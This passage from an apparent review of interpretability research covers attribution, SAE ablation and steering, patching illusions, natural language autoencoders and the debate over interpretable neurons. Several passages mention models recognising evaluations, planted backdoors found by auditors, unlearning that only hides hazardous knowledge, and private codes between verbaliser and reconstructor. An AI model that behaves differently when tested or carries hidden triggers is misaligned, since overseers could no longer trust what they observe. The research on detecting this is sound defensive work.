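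The theorem doesn't apply when the user knows that the model is linear, or to the gradient, which correctly predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes. It limits only what a user can infer from the scores, and the user can still test the model directly. For example, the user can copy an application 20 times, vary the income and run the model on each copy to find out whether a higher income would help. Attribution may still be useful for choosing which of a thousand inputs to vary first, but its scores are then suggestions to check by running the model.

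### Changing a concept inside the network

With concepts, researchers change the activations instead of the input. Using the earlier notation, where $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction, the two simplest interventions are

$$\text{ablation: } x \to x - f_i(x)\,d_i \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } x \to x + \alpha\, d_i$$

Ablation removes a feature to test whether the model's output depends on it. Steering adds more of the feature, at a chosen strength $\alpha$, to test whether the output changes in the expected direction. A feature can matter in normal operation even if removing it changes little, because other parts of the model may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) switched off one attention layer of a language model and found that a later layer often made up for the loss.

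Swapping one concept for another gives a more specific prediction than removing one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku as its standard. The model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature for Texas seemed to become active as an intermediate step toward "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and added one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label "Texas" had been wrong, the swap would probably have produced a different answer. One weakness is that the features came from a second network trained to imitate the model, although the answer came from the model itself.

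A swap can also change too much. If replacing "Texas" with "California" had changed all the model's answers about Dallas, the feature would stand for more than the state. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL* to measure this, using entities such as cities and Nobel laureates, with several attributes for each. Korznikov and colleagues based their causal-editing test on it. For example, changing the country of Paris should not change its language. The cause score is the share of intended changes that succeed, the isolation score is the share of other answers that stay the same, and the overall score is the average of the two.

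In Llama 2 7B, methods trained on labelled attributes did better on RAVEL than sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which use no labels. The best method had a large advantage because it was trained on both of RAVEL's goals at once. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) ran a similar test on GPT-2 small, using the countries and continents of cities, and the four SAEs they tried struggled to match even the model's neurons.

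Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an example that may explain some of these failures. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE trained to use as few active features as possible will learn one feature for each of the four combinations, because then only one is active at a time instead of two. Each feature would have a perfect label, such as "red circle". But giving a blue square the feature values of a red circle would change its shape along with its colour, so the dictionary would fail the isolation test. More generally, an SAE can find structure in the activations that the model doesn't use, and a test that only checks when a feature is active can't detect this.

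### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

A successful intervention is a poor reason to use a tool if a simpler method works better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models, using hundreds of concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. In the steering half of the benchmark, each method had to make the model include a concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so an answer that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores zero.

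Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while steering with SAE features scored below 0.2. The other half tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. SAEs also scored lower there than a very simple method that subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, much as ConEx does for images.

The low steering score for SAEs in AxBench came partly from choosing the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model produce it. Labels mostly describe what a feature responds to. Discarding features with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. The AxBench score therefore shows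 that a label based on activating text is a poor guide to what a feature will do, not that SAE dictionaries lack useful directions. This agrees with the weak relation Paulo and colleagues found between fuzzing scores and intervention scores.

SAEs have a better chance of helping with detection when data are scarce or messy, because a good dictionary might make the right concept easier to find. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, by comparing classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained on raw activations. The tests covered few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Adding SAE classifiers to a researcher's options gave no consistent improvement in any of these settings. SAE features helped uncover some faults in the datasets,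 but simple baselines uncovered them too.

SAE features are computed from the activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack. They could have done better only by making that information easier to use. All 113 questions were also about concepts the researchers already knew. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that the negative results concern known concepts and that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown ones.

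*Would this change your answer?* later tested whether SAE features help to explain behaviour whose cause is not known in advance. The researchers collected unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were renamed `a` and `b`. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged, for 1,294 such edits, whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to the SAE features active in the conversation changed its AUROC (the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one) by between −0.005 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The same tools have helped investigators with models deliberately trained to have a hidden quirk. Such a quirk often shows up as a concept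 unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already visible in the prompt and the difficulty is telling which part of the prompt matters.

Opus was allowed to read the features but not to steer with them, because steering would have come close to running the experiment it had to predict. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well SAEs work as tools for intervention.

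### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect and still support a false explanation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen with patching, in which researchers replace the part of an activation that lies along one direction with its value from another input.

Imagine a layer with two numbers, $(a, d)$. The number $a$ tracks a concept, being 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network reads it. The number $d$ controls the output but is always 0 in normal use. It is a dormant pathway. Now patch the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ in an input with the concept, $(1, 0)$, using its value from an input without it, $(-1, 0)$:

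$$(1,0) + \big[\big((-1,0) - (1,0)\big)\cdot v\big]\,v = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1)$$

The patch changes the output by moving $d$ from 0 to −1. It does this by turning the difference in $a$ between the two inputs into a change in $d$. Patching $a$ alone has no effect, because nothing later in the model depends on it, and patching $d$ alone has no effect, because $d$ is 0 in both inputs. From the changed output, a researcher would conclude that $v$ carries the concept and that the model uses it, even though the model never turns a difference in $a$ into a change in $d$ by itself.

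Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real language models, both when the models completed "Mary and John" sentences with the right name and when they recalled facts. An optimiser that searches for the direction with the largest effect tends to find them, because nothing in its objective favours the route the model normally uses. One check is to split the direction into the part that later layers can read and the part they can't, then patch only the readable part. In the example, that part is $d$, and patching it alone has no effect.

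Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this diagnosis. They argue that explanations most people would accept can also count as illusions by this definition, and that some of the cases resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. Even if the objection to the definition is right, the arithmetic above still holds, so a large effect from one patched direction needs support from another kind of evidence.

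### Averages that hide reversals

Researchers usually report the average effect of an intervention over a dataset, which can hide inputs on which the intervention has the opposite effect. Suppose steering raises the probability of the desired answer by 0.3 on 70 inputs and lowers it by 0.2 on the other 30. The average effect is +0.15, and it may rise smoothly as the steering gets stronger.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, describes steering a model with a direction meant to control whether it expresses support for gun rights. The average response rose smoothly, but individual examples responded very differently, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant fraction of them. The post also describes an SAE feature that seemed important for completing sentences about two names. The feature was involved only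 when the repeated name came first in the opening pair, as in "John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and not when the order was "Mary and John".

The post recommends reporting the spread of effects alongside the mean. Plotting every example would show reversals more plainly than a single number for the spread. Reporting the subset where the effect is cleanest brings back cherry-picking unless the researcher chose that subset beforehand or confirms the effect on new data.

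### Descriptions that identify without explaining

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, raise the question of what happens when a method scores its explanations without any intervention at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. If $h$ is the activation and $z$ the text, training reduces

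$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. For three Claude models the rebuilt activations explained about 60 to 80 percent of the variance. The result is much easier to read than a list of features. In its public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the company offered it as a way of "understanding what Claude thinks but doesn't say".

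Šekrst and Geld object that a text can be enough to find an activation without being true of it. In their example, a description *identifies* an activation by listing apologetic words that trigger it, such as "sorry", and then *characterises* it as a decision to break bad news gently. If the list is enough to reconstruct the activation, one could delete the characterisation, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would barely change. Even when a characterising phrase does affect the score, a false but related phrase can bring the reconstruction as close to the original activation as a true one. An intervention could test whether the characterisation is true, since suppressing a state that softens bad news should make the model's replies blunter.

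Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B and replaced specific claims with false ones, one at a time. Reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2 percent of the 1,517 claims. Paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect on reconstruction, but masking their content words made it much worse, so the score seems to depend on the gist. The 2 percent is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time.

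In small artificial models where every fact was known, Dingeto also found that verbalisers and reconstructors developed private codes, in which a false word reliably gave the reconstructor information. With an independently trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true claims kept their effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of such codes when they paraphrased and translated the descriptions from their own, much larger NLAs.

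*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked descriptions against the text the model had been reading. In four NLAs released by Anthropic, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name, and its description offered three different names, all wrong. Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. In three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, unsupported claims and information specific to the text both became more common as reconstruction improved.

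*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that reconstructing a model's activations more accurately did not necessarily reproduce the resulting behaviour more accurately.

### The case for NLAs, and a check that could fail

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had conceded several of this critique's premises before it was published. They say that the training objective does not require a description to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation, and they advise reading for recurring themes instead of single claims. They argue that the descriptions nevertheless turn out to be informative and can suggest hypotheses for other methods to test.

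The researchers also tested some descriptions by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

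In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also included information that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model return odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did. This result is more impressive than the couplet, because the edit did not mention odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the model's internal state affects its choice, but doubt that the result shows a *belief* about rewards. A representation of the instructions might respond to the edit in the same way. The effect was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it using the public version of the model.

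The dispute matters most for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises it is being tested. NLA descriptions suggested awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 where the model never mentioned it. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same results. The manipulations show that the NLA detects a real difference between the conditions, but they don't show which description of it is right.

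NLAs helped an AI agent find the root cause of a planted misalignment without access to the training data, while SAEs did not. For ordinary behaviour, however, *Would this change your answer?*, three of whose four authors were on the NLA team, found that NLA descriptions helped Opus predict the effects of edits no more than SAE features did. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but for edits that changed the behaviour, they explicitly linked the two only 0.6 percent of the time.

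The same paper questions how much NLAs add as a source of hypotheses. In its test, two older Claude models were given descriptions of four puzzling behaviours from the NLA paper, without the explanations. For each behaviour, the model's first three guesses included the NLA's suggested cause in at least 60 percent of attempts. The test was small, and someone had already chosen which behaviours to describe. NLAs may still be useful for scanning many transcripts to find behaviour worth investigating.

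Šekrst and Geld want researchers to test at least a sample of the characterising claims with a check that could refute them and that the verbaliser's training could not have adapted to. They suggest building on the couplet experiment. A researcher edits one claim, rebuilds the activation and checks whether the activation changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score gives that claim no support, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If it does, the researcher steers the model with the difference and compares the result with what the claim predicts. Until a claim has passed, they would print it in a separate field as a hypothesis, next to the error rate for claims that readers can check against the text.

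This standard seems reasonable, and meeting it takes less work than tracing a whole computation by hand. It would still need the same precautions as any other intervention. A success rate of one half could come from a claim that is half right on every prompt or from one that is right on some prompts and backwards on others. The reconstructor also doesn't have to use the model's own pathways, so the difference between two rebuilt activations could change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

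## Can single neurons be understood? One question under several tests

Between 2022 and 2026, researchers reported that people could understand anywhere from under 2 percent to about 90 percent of the neurons in a language model. They studied different models, but they also used different tests, and a neuron can easily pass one test and fail another. The question matters because researchers adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely in the belief that single neurons were too tangled to study. If they were wrong, they could study the model itself without first training a second network.

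### Four figures

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues had people judge neurons without knowing which model design each came from. On quick inspection, about 35 percent of the neurons in ordinary transformers seemed to represent an understandable concept, compared with 60 percent in a modified design where strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. Elhage and colleagues warned that the modified design might hide other concepts in the suppressed activations, which a later step scales up again. A rater who looks only at strong activations would miss these concepts.

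Bricken and colleagues got a much worse result in 2023, when their blinded rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14. That year, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activations from one short description. The predictions correlated above 0.7 with the true activations for about 1.7 percent of neurons. When they scored the same descriptions on random passages only, the share fell to about 0.2 percent.

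The high figure comes from Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, who started the OpenAI project that produced the low one. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay of October 2026, he cites 1.7 percent as that project's most generous measure. Neurons in recent models can have negative as well as positive activations, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

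| Result | Model | What was counted | Test | What counted as understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% and 60% (2022) | Ordinary and modified transformers | Neurons | Blinded raters took a quick look | An understandable concept |
| Median of 0 out of 14 (2023) | One-layer transformer | Neurons | One blinded rater saw text from every level of activation | Points on a rubric, where 0 means no hypothesis |
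| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | GPT-4 predicted activations from one description | A correlation above 0.7 |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Poles | Preliminary audits | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

Everything in the table changes between the third and fourth rows, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent doesn't measure how much clearer models have become. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and also seemed to have unrelated functions. It turned out to be detecting, in many cases, that the next word would be "boat". His tool had missed this because it used only earlier text. Someone who had worked this out could reasonably say they understood the neuron. But GPT-4, given only the description "the Titanic", would probably have predicted the highest activations on the wrong tokens.

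A limit of one description per neuron also lowers scores. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes vague labels to this limit, since many neurons respond to several distinct patterns. A neuron that responds to two clear patterns may fail a one-sentence test even if a person could describe both exactly. Researchers could test how much of the rise is due to the method by running the 2026 audit on GPT-2 XL and the 2023 test on Qwen3-32B.

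### The argument that researchers misread the evidence

Cammarata argues that the field gave up on neurons because of a few famous examples that he and others misread. One was a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1, which he found with Chris Olah in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this as superposition, thinking the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

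The other example is the neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share. Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, had ruled out such a similarity after looking at images optimised to excite the neuron. Photographs of cats and cars fit both interpretations, but testing the neuron on a V-shaped collar or a plain drawing of a V could distinguish them. The new interpretation also has to explain why the neuron fires for cat legs.

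If Cammarata is right, hand-picked examples made neurons seem harder to understand than they are, whereas the usual worry is that such examples make a tool look better than it is. But the case against neurons never rested only on such examples, because Bricken and colleagues and Bills and colleagues scored large numbers of neurons without selecting confusing ones. Cammarata replies that the tools were weak and the models old, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

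Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret when researchers first studied them. He reports that 99 to 100 percent are after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts in single neurons when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should do this most. Instead, he found that their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is the strongest part of his argument, because the experiment could have come out the other way.

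He proposes that neurons in language models develop new triggers from earlier ones, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron started by detecting "iy". During training it came to respond to "diy" as well, and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

A person who expects a link can find one between almost any two things. Watching a neuron develop during training partly guards against this, because researchers can check whether the intermediate steps appear. They could also show raters pairs of triggers taken from different neurons and count how often the raters still find a link. Without that control, it is hard to tell whether a neuron's triggers are actually related or a clever person has just found a way to connect them.

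### Poles, thresholds and second looks

Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes neurons look more monosemantic than counting whole neurons does. Suppose a neuron's positive activations mark chess and its negative ones mark tax law. Counted by pole, it is two units with one job each. If every neuron in a model were like this, 100 percent of poles would have one job, and no neuron would be monosemantic. Separating the signs is reasonable because positive and negative activations push the output in opposite directions, but readers need to know about it before comparing the 90 percent figure with older ones.

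The threshold for counting weak activations matters even more. Suppose 1 percent of a neuron's activations are strong, and its label fits 98 percent of those but only 30 percent of the weak ones. Counting only the strong activations gives a fit of 98 percent, while counting all of them gives about 31 percent.

Cammarata says the share of neurons that respond to only one thing depends on how weak an activation one counts, how deep the neuron is in the network, and what one regards as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one or two. He finds that weak activations mostly add related topics. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In small samples that he studied more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons did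 not respond to arbitrary mixtures of things. He included a percentage because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

He is also somewhat against applying one threshold to every neuron, since each has its own natural range. He may be right that their ranges differ, but whoever does the counting must then choose a separate threshold for each neuron, which makes the total hard for anyone else to check.

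Re-examining only the neurons that seem to have several jobs can also bias the count. Suppose 80 of 100 neurons seem to have one job, and closer study of the other 20 reveals that the jobs of 10 of them are linked, which raises the count to 90. If equally close study of the first 80 would have revealed an unrelated second job in 8 of them, the correct count is 82. Auditors therefore need to examine apparent successes as closely as apparent failures.

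### Keeping only the strongest activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) tested several of these claims on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata was a co-author. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token.

The researchers ranked the neurons in the chosen experts by how strongly they were active on a token, kept the top 7.8 percent (320 of 4,096) in each layer, and set the rest to zero. The model's average loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This supports paying less attention to weak activations, because the model performs almost as well on average without them. But a small average increase doesn't rule out large increases on a few tokens. The average would also rise by about 2.9 percent if the loss nearly doubled on 3 percent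 of tokens and stayed the same on the rest.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they built a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through neurons directly. If SAE features don't give a shorter account of a behaviour than neurons do, there is one less reason to train an SAE. But even a circuit with few neurons is hard to understand if nobody can say what those neurons do.

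Tigges and colleagues studied individual neurons by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output, then grouping similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare tornado mode. Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. The researchers say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also used random directions as a baseline. Claims about neurons need this comparison because annotators in a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found random directions in BERT as meaningful as neurons.

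The choice of model may have helped. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) tested how well small sets of neurons could identify a concept. Neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, where every neuron processes every token, and the gap grew as the router chose fewer experts. But Cammarata found the two kinds of model roughly similar.

Some of the difference may come from the router. If it sends mostly French text to one expert, the neurons there will seem to specialise in French whatever they compute. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked this in two mixture-of-experts models by grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before. The check did not include the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends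 much less on the token.

### How hard is random text?

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. In a test that used random text for comparison, a language model that read a description predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage.

This test is fairly easy because it compares activating passages with random text. Very few random passages mention Colorado, so the description "Colorado" would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but so would "American states" or "the Rocky Mountains". Passages about Utah or Denver would show which description is right. The test is also unlikely to reveal a second concept that rarely activates the neuron. If only one activating passage in a hundred is about tornadoes, a description that leaves them out will score almost as well as one that includes them.

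An accuracy of 95 percent may also be less useful than it appears. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are right for 95 percent of the passages where it fires and 95 percent of those where it doesn't. In a million passages, there would be 950 correct predictions that the neuron fires and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of these predictions would be right. The split between false predictions of firing and missed activations matters, because predictions that the neuron fires would be much more reliable if most of the errors were missed activations.

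The second test is harder. The researchers ablated a neuron, replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. If $L$ is the model's loss, one can write the share as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

where the ceiling is the best repair possible in the experiment. The descriptions recovered 73 percent. Suppose ablation raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and the best possible repair brings it back to 2.002. A recovery of 73 percent then repairs 0.0058 of the 0.010 that was lost, or 58 percent of the total damage. The result applies only where the neuron is strongly active. It is still better evidence than the 95 percent, because a description that gets the general topic right but the tokens wrong should do badly.

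The agents also used descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description captures something that increases the neuron's activation. But like images optimised to excite a unit, these extreme examples can't show what the neuron does on ordinary inputs.

### What a neuron adds to the output

So far, these tests have mostly judged a neuron by what sets it off. One can also judge it by what it does next. A neuron in a transformer adds its activation $a$, multiplied by a fixed list of numbers $w$, to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and updates:

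$$\text{contribution} = a\,w$$

A neuron can respond to any number of unrelated inputs, but it always adds a vector in the same direction, or in the opposite direction if its activation is negative. Neurons might therefore look simpler when judged by their outputs than by their inputs.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes software with scripture if judged by what activates it, but its output adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

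In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron with dozens of unrelated triggers could still add only one concept each time, so this doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons are monosemantic in the older sense. Also, if a neuron's direction promotes both "John" and "blue" but later layers use only one of them in any given text, an audit of individual cases might find a single contribution each time, although the neuron has two.

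They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons that still represent related concepts.

A few months earlier, other researchers at Anthropic had described neurons differently. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron's activation contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on context. This was a premise of their study, not a result. The two positions may be partly compatible, because a neuron can always add the same direction while different later parts of the network use that direction for different purposes.

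Whether a neuron's triggers or its outputs matter more depends on the use. An alarm for requests about explosives requires knowing when a neuron fires, while changing what the model writes requires knowing what the neuron adds to the output. The same distinction appeared in earlier work on steering with SAE features, where features chosen by their triggers often had little of the expected effect on the output.

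### Neurons put to work

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons for a concept, based on their top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and readings of their outputs. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, adding a neuron's output direction worked about as well as methods that need training.

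They also compared finetuned models, neuron by neuron, with the versions from before finetuning. Some of the finetuned models had planted backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour), and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. In another case, Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

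These results show that some neurons are useful, which is a weaker claim than that most have a clear meaning. A search through hundreds of thousands of neurons needs to find only a few good ones for each concept. But a description that merely sounds right can't pass these tests, because the results depend on whether the text is actually harmful and whether the auditor finds the planted behaviour.

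### Larger models and stranger text

Tigges and colleagues found their sparsity result in one model. inneratom-ai tested the idea on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9 percent, rather than the share of neurons to keep, and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within that limit.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token rose about 20-fold.

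| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so an allowance of 2.9 percent is smaller in absolute terms. It is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0 and 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0. This stricter limit may explain part of the 20-fold increase, but probably not all of it.

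The study also revises the 7.8 percent figure. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because it processes every token. With that expert included, their procedure keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12 percent.

These results are consistent with Cammarata's estimate, since each of the 286,000 neurons could have a single clear job. But the percentage of clear neurons is a poor measure of how much work it takes to understand a model. If 2 to 4 percent of the neurons needed in the largest Gemma 3 model were not understood, as Cammarata estimates for poles in Qwen3-32B, that would leave about 5,700 to 11,400 neurons unexplained on every token.

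Another objection, from *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), is that a description that works on familiar text may fail where it matters most, because interpretability is supposed to warn people about behaviour they haven't seen. The post suggests testing neurons on made-up sequences whose rules the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to make models behave oddly, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. It reports no experiments of its own, but the concern has a precedent in BERT, where neurons seemed to have a different meaning in each corpus.

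The same post proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone. *Would this change your answer?* found that SAE features and natural language autoencoders improved on reading the prompt little or not at all. Researchers could apply the same test to neurons.

### What people mean by "understood"

Some critics are answering a different question from Cammarata's. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01 percent. That can be true even if 90 percent of poles have one main job. Labelling every neuron wouldn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer, just as listing each factory worker's tasks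 wouldn't explain how the factory makes a car. Cammarata calls the importance of combinations an open question. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata's claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

Researchers disagree partly about where superposition occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to compress concepts in the residual stream but not in the neurons that Cammarata studies. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. If she is right, neurons could be fairly easy to interpret even though the stream that connects them is still hard to interpret.

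Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are the best units to study, and the answer depends on what neurons are compared with as well as on the test. Bau and colleagues found that single units in AlexNet matched far more nameable concepts than random combinations of units did. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in the same network give a less complete and less interpretable account than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A high score for neurons therefore can't show whether SAEs are worth training unless SAE features from the same model are scored on the same test.

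The remaining dispute is about the 90 percent figure, which researchers can settle by experiment. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test it. To be convincing, such a study would have to define in advance the weakest activation that counts and how related two triggers must be to count as one job, since Cammarata's own caveats show that these two choices could change the result a lot.
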